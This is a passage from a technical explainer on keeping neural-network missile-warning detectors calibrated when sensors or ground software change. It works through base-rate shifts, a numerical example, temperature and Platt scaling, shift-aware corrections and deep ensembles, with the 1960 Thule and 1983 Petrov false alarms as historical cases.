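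*A changed base rate* alters the share of tracks that are real, while real launches and false tracks each look as they did before. If a more sensitive sensor passes four times as many false tracks of the same kinds, the odds that each track is real fall to a quarter of their previous value, which subtracts 1.39 from the log-odds. A track that the detector scores at 90 percent is then 69 percent likely to be real. If a war instead raises the base rate to one in ten, a track that the detector scores at 20 percent is 97 percent likely to be a missile. Correcting for a changed base rate is easy once the new rate is known, because every track's log-odds need the same adjustment.

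*Changed signal meaning* alters the likelihood ratio, so the same reading is stronger or weaker evidence of a launch than before. This happens when a sensor becomes noisier, when an adversary fields a missile with a dimmer plume, or when new ground software calculates brightness differently, so that a reading of 40 no longer stands for the same amount of heat. No general formula can correct for this, because the likelihood ratio might change for some readings and not others. Comparing unlabelled data from the old and new sensors can reveal a change in the mix of inputs, but it may not show a change in their meaning. Detecting that requires tracks from the new sensor that someone has identified as real or false.

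A new satellite usually brings all three changes at once. Its orbit changes the mix of scenes, its sensitivity changes the number of false tracks, and its optics and processing change what each reading means.

### The sensors now being replaced

American missile warning is going through such a replacement. The Defense Support Program grew to 23 satellites, the last launched in 2007, and its final two retired in September 2026. Albon notes that its infrared sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. A detector has to distinguish such heat sources from missiles, and they will look different in each new sensor's data.

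The main system in service is now SBIRS, which Space Systems Command describes as six primary satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits. The Space Force is developing successors in at least three kinds of orbit:

- In geosynchronous orbit, the Space Force had planned to launch the first next-generation satellite in late 2025 but postponed it to March 2026 at the earliest, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025).
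- In medium orbit, the first two planes will hold 12 satellites, and BAE Systems is designing 10 more (Space Systems Command's *USSF’s Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone* gives both numbers). In July 2025 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the first launch had slipped from late 2026 to spring 2027.
- In low orbit, the Space Development Agency (2025) ordered 72 more satellites in December 2025, for about $3.5 billion.

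The same missile will look very different from low orbit and from geosynchronous orbit. With a lens of the same size, a low-orbit satellite about 1,000 kilometres from a rocket plume receives roughly 1,300 times as much of its heat as a geosynchronous satellite 36,000 kilometres away. The ground also moves quickly through the low-orbit satellite's view, whereas the geosynchronous satellite's view is nearly fixed.

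The low-orbit satellites will also need regular replacement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a plan to award contracts for a new batch every two years and replace each batch about five years after launch (*Space Development Agency Should Be More Realistic and Transparent About Risks*, 2026). At the Space Force's 2023 rate, collecting enough launches for a precise calibration curve would take about three of those five years. It would take less time if launches were more frequent, as in recent wars, but many of them would come from a few regions and a few types of missile.

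Ground software is changing too. The FORGE software that the Space Force accepted in September 2025 included new processing of mission data. Space Operations Command expects FORGE to support SBIRS and the new satellites in geosynchronous, polar, medium and low orbit. Space Systems Command had already awarded SciTec $259 million in April 2025 for further FORGE processing. For a classifier that works on processed tracks, new software can therefore amount to a change of sensor even when the satellite stays the same.

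### Two alarms from unfamiliar conditions

On 5 October 1960, a new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported what appeared to be a large missile attack from the direction of the Soviet Union. Accounts of the incident say the warning computers put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent. The radar had been working for only a few days, and it was picking up echoes from the moon rising over Norway. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, much longer than it takes to reach a missile and return. The designers had not allowed for such late echoes, and the system apparently mistook them for echoes of more recent pulses from much nearer objects. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

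On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service the previous year reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The system gave the warning its highest level of reliability. Its satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rocket plume would show against dark space instead of the bright Earth. That night the sun, the satellite and high clouds over a missile field lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like plumes. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

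Neither system used a neural network, and neither certainty level was a probability tested against outcomes. But both errors came from a condition the designers had not included, and a learned detector can fail the same way on a new sensor. Both systems reported certainty at or near the maximum, so the officers could not tell from it that conditions were unusual and had to rely on evidence from outside the sensor.

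### A worked example

The following detector is invented, but its base rate is the one the Space Force reported. It gives each track a single score, s. The scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for false tracks and 6 for real launches. There are 1,200 false tracks for each real one and 6,500 tracks a month, of which 5.4 on average are real.

The height of a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation σ is proportional to e^(−(s−m)²/2σ²). With σ = 1, dividing the curve for real launches by the curve for false tracks and taking the logarithm gives

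log likelihood ratio = s²/2 − (s − 6)²/2 = 6s − 18

Adding the base-rate log-odds of −7.09 gives 6s − 25.09, the log-odds that a track is real. The detector has learned this formula exactly, so it is perfectly calibrated on the old sensor. A track with a score of 5 has log-odds of 4.91, which is a 99.3 percent probability of being real.

Now the Space Force connects the detector to a noisier sensor. The average scores are still 0 and 6, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for both kinds of track. The log likelihood ratio is now (6s − 18)/1.5², so each score is weaker evidence than before. The base rate has not changed, so at a score of 5 the correct log-odds are 12/1.5² − 7.09 = −1.76, a probability of 15 percent, but the detector still reports 99.3 percent.

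| Score | Probability the detector states | Correct probability on the new sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 0.083% | 0.083% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15% |
| 6 | 99.998% | 71% |
| 7 | 99.999995% | 97% |

The stated probabilities are too high for scores above 3 and too low for scores below 3. At a score of 2, the stated probability of a launch is too low by a factor of 28. For strategic warning, the errors at high scores matter most. A score of 6 is the average for a real launch, but on the new sensor nearly three in ten tracks with that score are false.

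Over a month, the change has the following effects on average.

| | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Real launches | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Sum of the stated probabilities | 5.4 | 25 |
| Tracks stated above 50% | 5.3 | 22 |
| Share of those that are real | 98% | 22% |
| Tracks scoring above 5 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Share of those that are real | 99.96% | 59% |

A track that scores exactly 5 has a 15 percent chance of being real, but 59 percent of all tracks above 5 are real, because scores of 6 and 7 are much stronger evidence. The detector gives every track above 5 at least a 99.3 percent probability of being real. An officer who trusted it would expect at most about one false track in 140, but about two in five would be false.

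At the 50 percent threshold, false alarms rise from about one a year with the old sensor to about 17 a month with the new one. At the 90 percent threshold, the detector's net benefit falls from +4.9 launches a month to −67.

Most measures computed over the whole stream barely change. The expected calibration error is about 0.003, which is the 20 excess launches in the sum of the probabilities divided by 6,500 tracks. At the 50 percent threshold, the detector still classifies 99.7 percent of tracks correctly. A randomly chosen real launch scores higher than a randomly chosen false track 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 99.999 percent on the old sensor. The detector would probably pass an acceptance test based on any of these figures. Comparing the sum of the probabilities with the number of confirmed launches would expose the fault in the first month, because the sum is 25, almost five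 times the 5.4 launches.

A better sensor also makes the detector miscalibrated. If the standard deviation fell to 0.8, a score of 4 would mean a 91 percent chance of a real launch, but the detector would still report 25 percent. Troops who take shelter only above 50 percent would ignore a warning they should have acted on.

For the noisier sensor, the correct log-odds are a simple function of the stated ones:

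correct log-odds = 0.44 × stated log-odds − 3.94

The slope of 0.44 is 1/2.25, the factor by which the noise weakens the evidence. The noise does not change the base rate, which contributes −7.09 to the detector's log-odds. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.44 shrinks that contribution to −3.15, and the intercept adds back the missing −3.94.

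## Temperature scaling and other corrections fitted after training

Corrections fitted after training leave the network's weights unchanged and use a small function to convert its output probabilities into better-calibrated ones. Most are about as simple as the one for the detector in the running example, which needs only a slope of 0.44 and an intercept of −3.94. Fitting the function takes seconds, and it works even if a contractor supplies the detector as a sealed product. But the fit requires labelled tracks, and a new sensor has very few of those when it enters service.

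### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, the temperature T. Fitting and using it takes four steps:

1. Before training, engineers set aside a calibration set, a sample of labelled tracks that the network never learns from.
2. After training, they run the network on the calibration set and record each track's logit z_i and its outcome y_i (1 for real, 0 for false).
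3. They search for the T that gives the lowest log loss when each track's probability is p_i = 1/(1+e^(−z_i/T)).
4. In service, the software divides every logit by this T before converting it to a probability.

Dividing the logits by a temperature T moves every probability towards 50 percent if T is above 1, and away from it if T is below 1. For example, an overtrained detector might give every track a logit of 6 or −6 and be right 95 percent of the time. Its log loss is lowest when 6/T equals the log-odds of 95 percent, which is 2.94, so the best T is 2.04. This lowers its confidence from 99.75 to 95 percent and its log loss from 0.30 to 0.20.

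The search for T is easy because the loss normally has a single lowest point. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this holds if the network puts at least one calibration track on the wrong side of 50 percent. If the network classifies every track correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every probability toward 0 or 100 percent.

Missile data make this failure likely. On its old sensor, the detector in the running example averages about 0.28 mistakes in a month of 6,500 tracks, so about three months in four contain none. An engineer who fitted T to one of those months would get a detector that is always certain. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring T to be at least 1, so that the correction cannot raise confidence, or slightly smoothing the labels.

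Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017 by testing it against five other corrections on 19 combinations of network and dataset. It had the lowest expected calibration error in ten of them. It cut the error from 16.5 to 1.3 percent for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 6.6 to 1.8 percent for a network that sorted film reviews into two classes. On a set of news articles for which the network was already well calibrated, the error rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.91 percent.

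Matrix scaling, the most flexible correction, raised the 110-layer network's calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 25.5 percent because it had to fit about 10,000 parameters to 5,000 calibration images. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration in these networks was simple enough to fix with a simple correction.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, adds an intercept:

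corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

This is the logistic regression that measures calibration slope and intercept, used here as a correction. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. Mattei and Loureiro trace that case to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used it to test whether probability forecasts were calibrated.

Temperature scaling has no intercept, which is an advantage when there are many categories. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear correction that never changes which category the network ranks highest, so it cannot reduce accuracy. With two categories, however, the lack of an intercept means that a logit of zero stays at zero. A track that the detector scores at 50 percent stays at 50 percent at any temperature, even if the true probability is 2 percent.

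Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability never falls as the stated probability rises. It groups the calibration tracks by the merging procedure described for reliability diagrams and uses each group's observed rate as the corrected probability. With enough data, it can correct errors that no straight line on the log-odds scale could.

Its weakness with rare events is that an observed rate can be exactly zero. Every track that scores below the lowest-scoring real launch in the calibration set gets a probability of 0. If the set contains 100 launches and the next launch is of the same kind, there is a 1 in 101 chance that it will score below all of them and also get a probability of 0. With ten launches, the chance is 1 in 11. Similarly, tracks that score above every false one in the set get a probability of 1.

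The usefulness of a calibration set therefore depends on how many launches it contains, not on its total size. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images for CIFAR-100, but 5,000 randomly chosen tracks would include only about four real launches. Engineers can add recordings of more launches, but a fitted intercept will then reflect the artificial base rate, so they need to subtract the difference in log-odds between the artificial and real base rates.

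The largest comparison of these methods is *CalArena* by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), which includes 1,159 two-class experiments. Averaged over three groups of tasks, the best methods were Platt scaling and two similar methods, beta calibration and quadratic scaling. All three fit a smooth curve with only a few parameters to the log-odds. On the largest group of tasks, methods that sort predictions into bins gave a worse Brier score than no correction, although they did well on expected calibration error.

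Platt scaling also made that group's predictions worse when the software applied it to the probabilities instead of the log-odds. Engineers should check which version their software uses, since 0.01 percent and 0.0001 percent are almost the same number as probabilities but differ by 4.6 as log-odds. *CalArena* does not test dataset shift, so it can only show which correction to choose when the calibration data match the data the classifier receives in use.

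*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression under four altered conditions within one dataset. The calibration slopes, ideally 1, were 0.76, 0.79, 0.95 and 0.90 after temperature scaling and 0.14, 0.17, 0.27 and 0.22 after isotonic regression. Temperature scaling lowered the Brier score in all four conditions, by 0.0002 to 0.0074. Isotonic regression raised it in three, by up to 0.056, and lowered it by 0.0037 in the other. Virdee's first analysis pooled the conditions, which hid this reversal. This is one more reason to report each sensor and scene separately.

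Slopes as low as 0.14 mean that the corrected probabilities were far too extreme, as expected from a method that produces zeros and ones from a small calibration set. But the study is weak evidence about missile detectors, because Virdee does not describe the dataset, the classifier or the four conditions, reports no confidence intervals for the slopes or Brier scores, and makes no claim beyond the one dataset.

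### Why an old temperature may not fit a new sensor

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, calibration and test data all came from the same distribution. A fitted T reflects how overconfident the network was on the calibration set, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the network will be equally overconfident on other data.

The running example is an extreme case because the detector is perfectly calibrated on the old sensor. The best T for the old tracks is therefore exactly 1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. On the noisier sensor, the detector still gives a 99.3 percent probability to a track that has a 15 percent chance of being real.

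Tests on images show the same problem in less extreme form, and some of those most similar to missile warning use satellite and aerial photographs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image networks on such photographs, fitting the temperature on 400 clear images from each of four datasets. Under heavy simulated cloud, the expected calibration error was about 0.40 both with and without the correction. The paper also searched 152 papers on networks for satellite and aerial imagery and found none that reported a measure of probability calibration. Where the word "calibration" appeared, it referred to adjusting the sensor's brightness readings. Buyers of a detector for a new satellite should ask the contractor which meaning applies.

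*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that for recent image networks, corrections fitted on clean images improved calibration under mild corruption but could worsen it under severe shifts. This can happen when a network is underconfident on clean images. Its fitted T is then below 1, which raises its confidence on all images, including the corrupted ones it gets wrong.

### Shrinking towards 50 percent or towards the base rate

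Suppose the engineers somehow learn that the new sensor's noise has weakened the evidence by a factor of 2.25, and they set T to 2.25.

| Score | Detector states | With T = 2.25 | Correct on the new sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 0.083% | 4.1% | 0.083% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 1.2% |
| 4.18 | 50% | 50% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90% | 15% |
| 6 | 99.998% | 99.2% | 71% |

The probabilities above 50 percent improve a little but remain far too high. Those below 50 percent all rise, and the probability at a score of 3, which was correct before the correction, becomes 50 times too high. The sum of the stated probabilities over a month rises from 25 to 42, although an average month has only 5.4 launches. The number of tracks above 50 percent stays at 22 a month, because changing the temperature does not change the score at which the detector reports 50 percent, which is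 4.18.

A better choice of T would not help much, because one number is not enough to describe this error. Even with unlimited labelled tracks from the new sensor, minimising log loss would give a T of about 1.6, and the detector would report 95 percent at a score of 5.

Platt scaling repairs it exactly, with a slope of 1/2.25 and an intercept of −3.94. The same result is possible without fitting an intercept. Since the noise leaves the base rate as it was, the engineers should divide only the likelihood ratio by T:

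corrected log-odds = (stated log-odds − old base-rate log-odds) / T + new base-rate log-odds

At a score of 5, the log likelihood ratio is 4.91 + 7.09 = 12. Dividing by 2.25 gives 5.33, and adding −7.09 gives log odds of −1.76, which corresponds to the correct probability of 15 percent. Engineers who know the base rate fit one number instead of two, which helps when labelled launches are scarce. If the base rate has changed as well, they replace −7.09 with the log odds of the new rate.

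The two ways of shrinking differ most when the detector's signal carries the least information. As T grows, ordinary temperature scaling moves every track's probability toward 50 percent, which would amount to 3,250 expected launches in a month of 6,500 tracks. Dividing the log-likelihood ratio by T moves every probability toward the base rate of 0.083 percent, or 5.4 expected launches. The second limit is the right one, because a signal that carries no information should leave the probability at the base rate.

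The difference is easy to miss in image-recognition research. Guo and colleagues point out that with K categories, a very high temperature gives each one a probability of 1/K. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories with equal numbers of images, so 1/K is also the base rate. A warning detector has two categories, one of them 1,200 times as common as the other, so a high temperature moves the probability of the rarer one towards 1/2, far above its base rate. A correction that performs well on a balanced benchmark can therefore give a command centre many moderately high probabilities of attack.

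Shrinking the likelihood ratio corrects the example exactly only because the noise weakened all the evidence by the same factor. If the new sensor instead added 1 to every score, the correct log-odds would be the stated log-odds minus 6. Platt scaling could make that correction with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −6, but no value of T in the formula above could. An engineer with enough labelled launches should fit both the slope and the intercept, then check whether the intercept matches the one implied by the base rate.

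### Corrections built for shift

A new sensor has few labelled tracks at first, so several research groups have looked for corrections that need no labels from it. Each method relies instead on an assumption about the new condition.

#### Imitating the new condition

In 2021, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, added random noise to the calibration set before fitting corrections. They used ten noise strengths, chosen so that the network's accuracy fell in even steps to the level of guessing. The noisy images kept their labels, so any standard correction could be fitted to them.

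They then tested 11 networks on other kinds of distortion. For one trained on CIFAR-10, the average calibration error was 0.323 uncorrected, 0.158 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.053 with a temperature fitted on the noisy images. Fitting on noisy images improved temperature scaling for nine of the 11 networks and isotonic regression for all of them. However, it made temperature scaling about as poorly calibrated on familiar images as no correction. Isotonic regression mostly avoided this problem, probably because a flexible curve can adjust low and high confidence differently.

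The method assumes that the artificial damage resembles the real change. In the running example, if engineers add noise to old recordings until the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, Platt scaling on those recordings gives exactly the right correction before the satellite is launched. If they add only enough noise to reach 1.2, the corrected detector reports 78 percent at a score of 5, when the true probability is 15 percent. Added noise also cannot simulate a sensor that is better than the old one.

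Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, used unlabelled new data to choose the temperature. They fitted one temperature to the calibration set and one to each of five increasingly pixelated copies of it. They then used the temperature from the set on which the network's average confidence was closest to its average confidence on the new images. A sample of 100 new images was enough to measure that average. On black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet categories, the calibration error was 22.3 percent uncorrected, 16.1 percent with ordinary temperature scaling and 10.7 percent with this method.

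This assumes that a change in average confidence shows how badly the data have degraded. For a missile detector, the change could equally be caused by a war. In the running example, the noisier sensor raises the sum of the stated probabilities from 5.4 to 25 a month, but five times as many real launches would have much the same effect. A detector that lowered its confidence after every such rise would be trusted least during a real attack.

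#### Reweighting the old data

Importance weighting keeps the old labelled tracks but weights each kind by its share on the new sensor divided by its share in the old data. In the earlier example of tracks scored at 70 percent, a new orbit raised the share over cloud from 50 to 80 percent. Each old cloud track would get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each ocean track 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which brings the weighted share of real tracks to the correct 58 percent.

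*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. The same input must still have the same probability of belonging to each class, and the old data must cover the inputs that the new sensor will produce. A noisier sensor violates the first condition, and a satellite in a new kind of orbit may violate the second. The weights are also hard to estimate when the old and new data differ greatly. In tests by Salvador and colleagues, two methods of this kind had errors of 38.8 and 52.2 percent on the sketches, much worse than with no correction.

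#### Learning from several known sensors

Yu, Bates and colleagues, in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), use data from several known sources, such as different hospitals or cameras. They fit a separate temperature to each source, then fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the network's internal representation of an input, so each new input gets its own temperature.

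One test used microscope images of cells, with four experiments for calibration and 14 others for testing. One network's average calibration error on the 14 test experiments was 26.2 percent uncorrected, 13.8 percent with a single temperature and 5.3 percent with predicted temperatures. Across three datasets, predicted temperatures beat a single temperature on more than half of the new sources and did slightly worse on the rest.

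Yu and colleagues expect good results when the new source resembles one of the known sources or a mixture of them. A seventh satellite of a type that already has six in orbit might meet that condition. The first missile-tracking satellites in medium orbit probably would not, because no earlier sensor had a similar view.

#### Measuring how unfamiliar a track is

*Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) introduced density-aware calibration. For each input, the method measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example in several of the network's layers. The temperature is a weighted sum of these distances plus a constant, and no weight can be negative, so greater distance never raises confidence. Engineers fit the weights on an ordinary calibration set, without needing several sources or a guess about the shift.

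The method reduced the calibration error of one CIFAR-100 network, averaged over clean and corrupted images, from 11.5 percent with ordinary temperature scaling to 6.5 percent. Gains were smaller for most other networks. For a vision transformer that was already well calibrated, the error was 3.8 percent uncorrected, 4.2 percent with an ordinary temperature and 3.8 percent with the distance-based one. The method assumes that the network's layers place unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones, so a dim new missile whose track the network places near ordinary glare would not trigger the correction.

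Used as published, it would also move the probabilities of unfamiliar tracks towards 50 percent. Suppose a new kind of cloud reflection produces a track that the detector scores at 0.01 percent, and the track's distance from the training data gives it a T of 4. The probability rises to 9 percent, which is above the 5 percent at which a theatre commander might send troops to shelter. If the software divides only the log of the likelihood ratio by 4, the probability rises to 0.05 percent. The other methods that adjust a temperature need the same change before anyone uses them on rare events.

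#### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly combine these ideas. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) lists versions that learn input-specific temperatures from artificially altered data or from additional known sources, and notes that such methods often need extra computation or assumptions. Its own method uses frequency filtering, which separates coarse patterns in an image from fine detail, to make calibration more robust without any information about the new condition. It is still unclear whether such filtering prepares a network for the way a new sensor changes the data.

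*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents SMART, which sets each input's temperature from the gap between the network's two highest logits. It works with as few as 50 calibration examples, and it also did well on shifted images. It assumes that the relationship between gap and temperature on the old data also holds on the new. In a two-class detector, the gap is the size of the log-odds, so SMART gives familiar and unfamiliar tracks with the same score the same temperature. On the noisier sensor, it would still report 50 percent at a score of 4.18.

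## Deep ensembles

Most corrections fitted after training adjust one network's log-odds, so an ordinary track and a very strange one with the same log-odds usually get the same probability. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. If a track is unlike anything in the training data, the networks may score it very differently, and the average will be less extreme than most of the individual probabilities.

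Researchers had long combined networks to raise accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed doing so to get better probabilities. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Choose one network design and train it with a proper scoring rule, such as log loss.
2. Make several copies, five by default, each with different random starting weights.
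3. Train every copy on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. In service, run all the copies on each input and average their probabilities.

Adding slightly altered inputs during training, chosen to raise the loss, helped only on some datasets. Training each member on a separate random sample of the data, as older ensembles of decision trees did, made the results worse. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, so if engineers had 100 recorded launches, each member would learn from about 63 of them.

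On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2 percent of images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1 percent, and an ensemble of ten 18.7 percent. The log loss fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then to 0.79, so most of the improvement came from the first five networks.

### Why members disagree on strange inputs

Every member has to fit the same training examples, so the members give similar answers on inputs like those. On other inputs, their answers depend largely on the starting weights, because many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well.

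Averaging the members' predictions can offset the overconfidence far from the training data that follows from the theorem about ReLU networks. Each member still becomes nearly certain there, but some may favour a launch and others a false track. If three of five favour a launch, the average probability of a launch approaches 60 percent. The average approaches certainty only if all five agree. If their choices were independent coin tosses, that would happen once in 16 times, but networks trained on the same data will agree more often.

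Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this by training networks on handwritten digits and then running them on images of letters. As they added members, the averaged probabilities for letters became more evenly spread over the ten digits, as they should for images that show no digit. The members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike the training images and agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

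### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Suppose five members score one track as follows.

| Member | Log-odds | Probability that the track is real |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 99.9% |
| B | 5 | 99.3% |
| C | 4 | 98% |
| D | −1 | 27% |
| E | −3 | 5% |
| Average | 2.4, which is 92% | 66% |

Averaging the probabilities gives 66 percent, while averaging the log-odds and converting the average to a probability gives 92 percent. The results differ because one extreme member can shift the average log-odds much more than the average probability. If member A's log-odds were 20 instead of 7, the average log-odds would rise to 5, or 99.3 percent, but the average probability would still be 66 percent. Since log-odds can grow without limit on unfamiliar inputs, averaging probabilities is the safer choice for a new sensor.

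Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each pooling rule is correct. Averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which, a fair description of five networks that have each extrapolated differently from the training data. Averaging log-odds is correct when every source repeats the same evidence.

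An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities also never has a worse Brier score than its members have on average, though its best member may do better. The improvement equals the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.17 for the track in the table. Averaging therefore lowers the Brier penalty from a member average of 0.60 to 0.43 if the track is false, and from 0.29 to 0.12 if it is real. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity, which holds for any data, including data from a new sensor.

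Averaging the members' probabilities has a further advantage for rare events. The ensemble's expected number of launches over a month is the average of the members' expected numbers, so averaging cannot inflate it as a high temperature does. But a single member can still raise an alarm. If one member assigns a track a probability of 50 percent and the other four assign 0.01 percent, the average is 10 percent, above the 5 percent at which a theatre commander might send troops to shelter. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 0.06 percent.

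### When every member makes the same mistake

In the running example, the detector learned the correct formula for the old sensor. Five networks trained on the same tracks would all learn it too. On the noisier sensor, each would output 99.3 percent for a track with a score of 5, so their average would also be 99.3 percent, although the true probability is 15 percent. The networks would not disagree, and adding more would not change the result.

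In this case, the error is in the data that all the members receive. Ground software that miscalculates brightness would have the same effect. So would the radar at Thule in 1960, which would have given five networks the same false distances to the moon.

Even when the inputs are sound, networks tend to share mistakes, because independently trained networks learn similar features (Wald, Ulrich and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring new ways*). *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images. For pairs of models, it averaged 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

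However, networks trained on the same data do not always agree. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) trained ensembles of three networks on data containing a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. When the shortcut was perfect, the members were fully confident but completely disagreed on virtually all the test images. Disagreement is therefore good evidence of a problem, but agreement is much weaker evidence that there is none.

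This matters if disagreement decides which tracks a person checks. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes such a rule, which sends uncertain cases to a radiologist. A warning centre that adopted it would send the track in the table to an operator, but not the track that all five members wrongly scored at 99.3 percent.

A second kind of sensor can expose that error because its own errors have different causes. Tammet and colleagues show that the two sensors' probabilities should not be averaged, because the likelihood ratios of independent sources multiply. In the dual-phenomenology example, infrared and radar signals that each justified a probability of 45 percent alone therefore justified 99.9 percent together. Two ensemble members that each gave 45 percent to the same infrared track would justify only about 45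 percent, because both estimates would be based on the same evidence.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

Calibrating each member of an ensemble does not usually make their average calibrated. Suppose a track is real exactly when it passes both a motion test and a heat test, and that half of all tracks pass each test, independently of the other. One network has learned only the motion test and another only the heat test. Each gives 50 percent to tracks that pass its test and zero to the rest, so each is perfectly calibrated. Their average is 50 percent for tracks that pass both tests, all of which are real, and 25 percent for tracks that pass only one, none of which are real. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a similar example.

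Statisticians knew of this problem before deep ensembles existed. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) traces it to Hora (2004) and credits Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with showing that averages of different calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events are generally underconfident.

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured how averaging neural networks' predictions affects calibration. On CIFAR-100, averaging overconfident members lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.8 to 5.9 percent. When they corrected each member with its own temperature before averaging, the members' ECE was 2.1 percent, but the ensemble's was 13.2 percent. Averaging had raised accuracy from 70.8 to 78.4 percent while lowering confidence, so the ensemble was underconfident. Averaging the uncorrected members and then fitting one temperature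 to the average gave an ECE of 3.4 percent and the best log loss and Brier score of all the versions.

They also tested networks trained on only 1,000 images with a technique that blends pairs of images and tends to make networks underconfident. On images with added noise, the calibration error was 6.6 percent for single networks, 15.1 percent for their averaged predictions and 1.7 percent for the averaged predictions with a temperature correction.

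That result should be applied cautiously when the shift is a new sensor. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the average was below 1, so the correction made every probability more extreme. This helps as long as the ensemble remains underconfident. If a new sensor makes the members overconfident in the same direction, the correction will worsen their shared error.

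*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) extended the comparison to images, chemical compounds, tables of numbers and news text. Fredsgaard and Schmidt fitted either a separate temperature to each member or one shared temperature that minimised the log loss of the average. The table gives the ensemble's ECE when they held back 5 percent of the data to fit the temperatures.

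| Task | Members | No correction | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Chemical compounds | 4 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Forest cover from map data | 8 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| News articles | 8 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

The shared temperature was never worse than separate ones, but it did better than no correction on only two of the four tasks. The compound task is the most like a warning detector's, since it has only two classes and little data, and any correction made the results worse there. About 160 compounds were available for fitting the temperature, and a new sensor might supply fewer labelled launches.

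A clearer gain came from early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-back data stops falling. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared stopping each member at its own best point with stopping all members when the loss of their average stopped falling. Stopping all members together gave lower error and log loss. Members trained for longer under this rule, which usually made them worse calibrated individually, but averaging offset much of this. Temperature scaling then added no significant benefit. Fredsgaard and Schmidt did not test any of these choices under dataset shift.

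Ensembles can also be underconfident in practical forecasting. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found this in El Niño forecasts, mainly at short range, where it worsened the log loss and Brier score. Temperature scaling corrected both scores.

Engineers building an attack detector should therefore average the networks' predictions first, then correct the average with a slope and an intercept, as they would for a single network.

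### Would one larger network do as well?

Ensembles usually do better than their members on shifted data, and many researchers credited this to disagreement among the members. Abe and colleagues tested that explanation on ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Their shifted data included newly collected photographs and artificially corrupted ones.

Ensemble members disagreed more on the shifted images because those images more often made each member unsure. When Abe and colleagues compared images on which the individual members were equally unsure, disagreement was almost the same on familiar and shifted data. A warning centre that measures disagreement may therefore learn little more about whether a track is unfamiliar than it could from the members' own probabilities.

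They then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a new set of photographs. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the new set.

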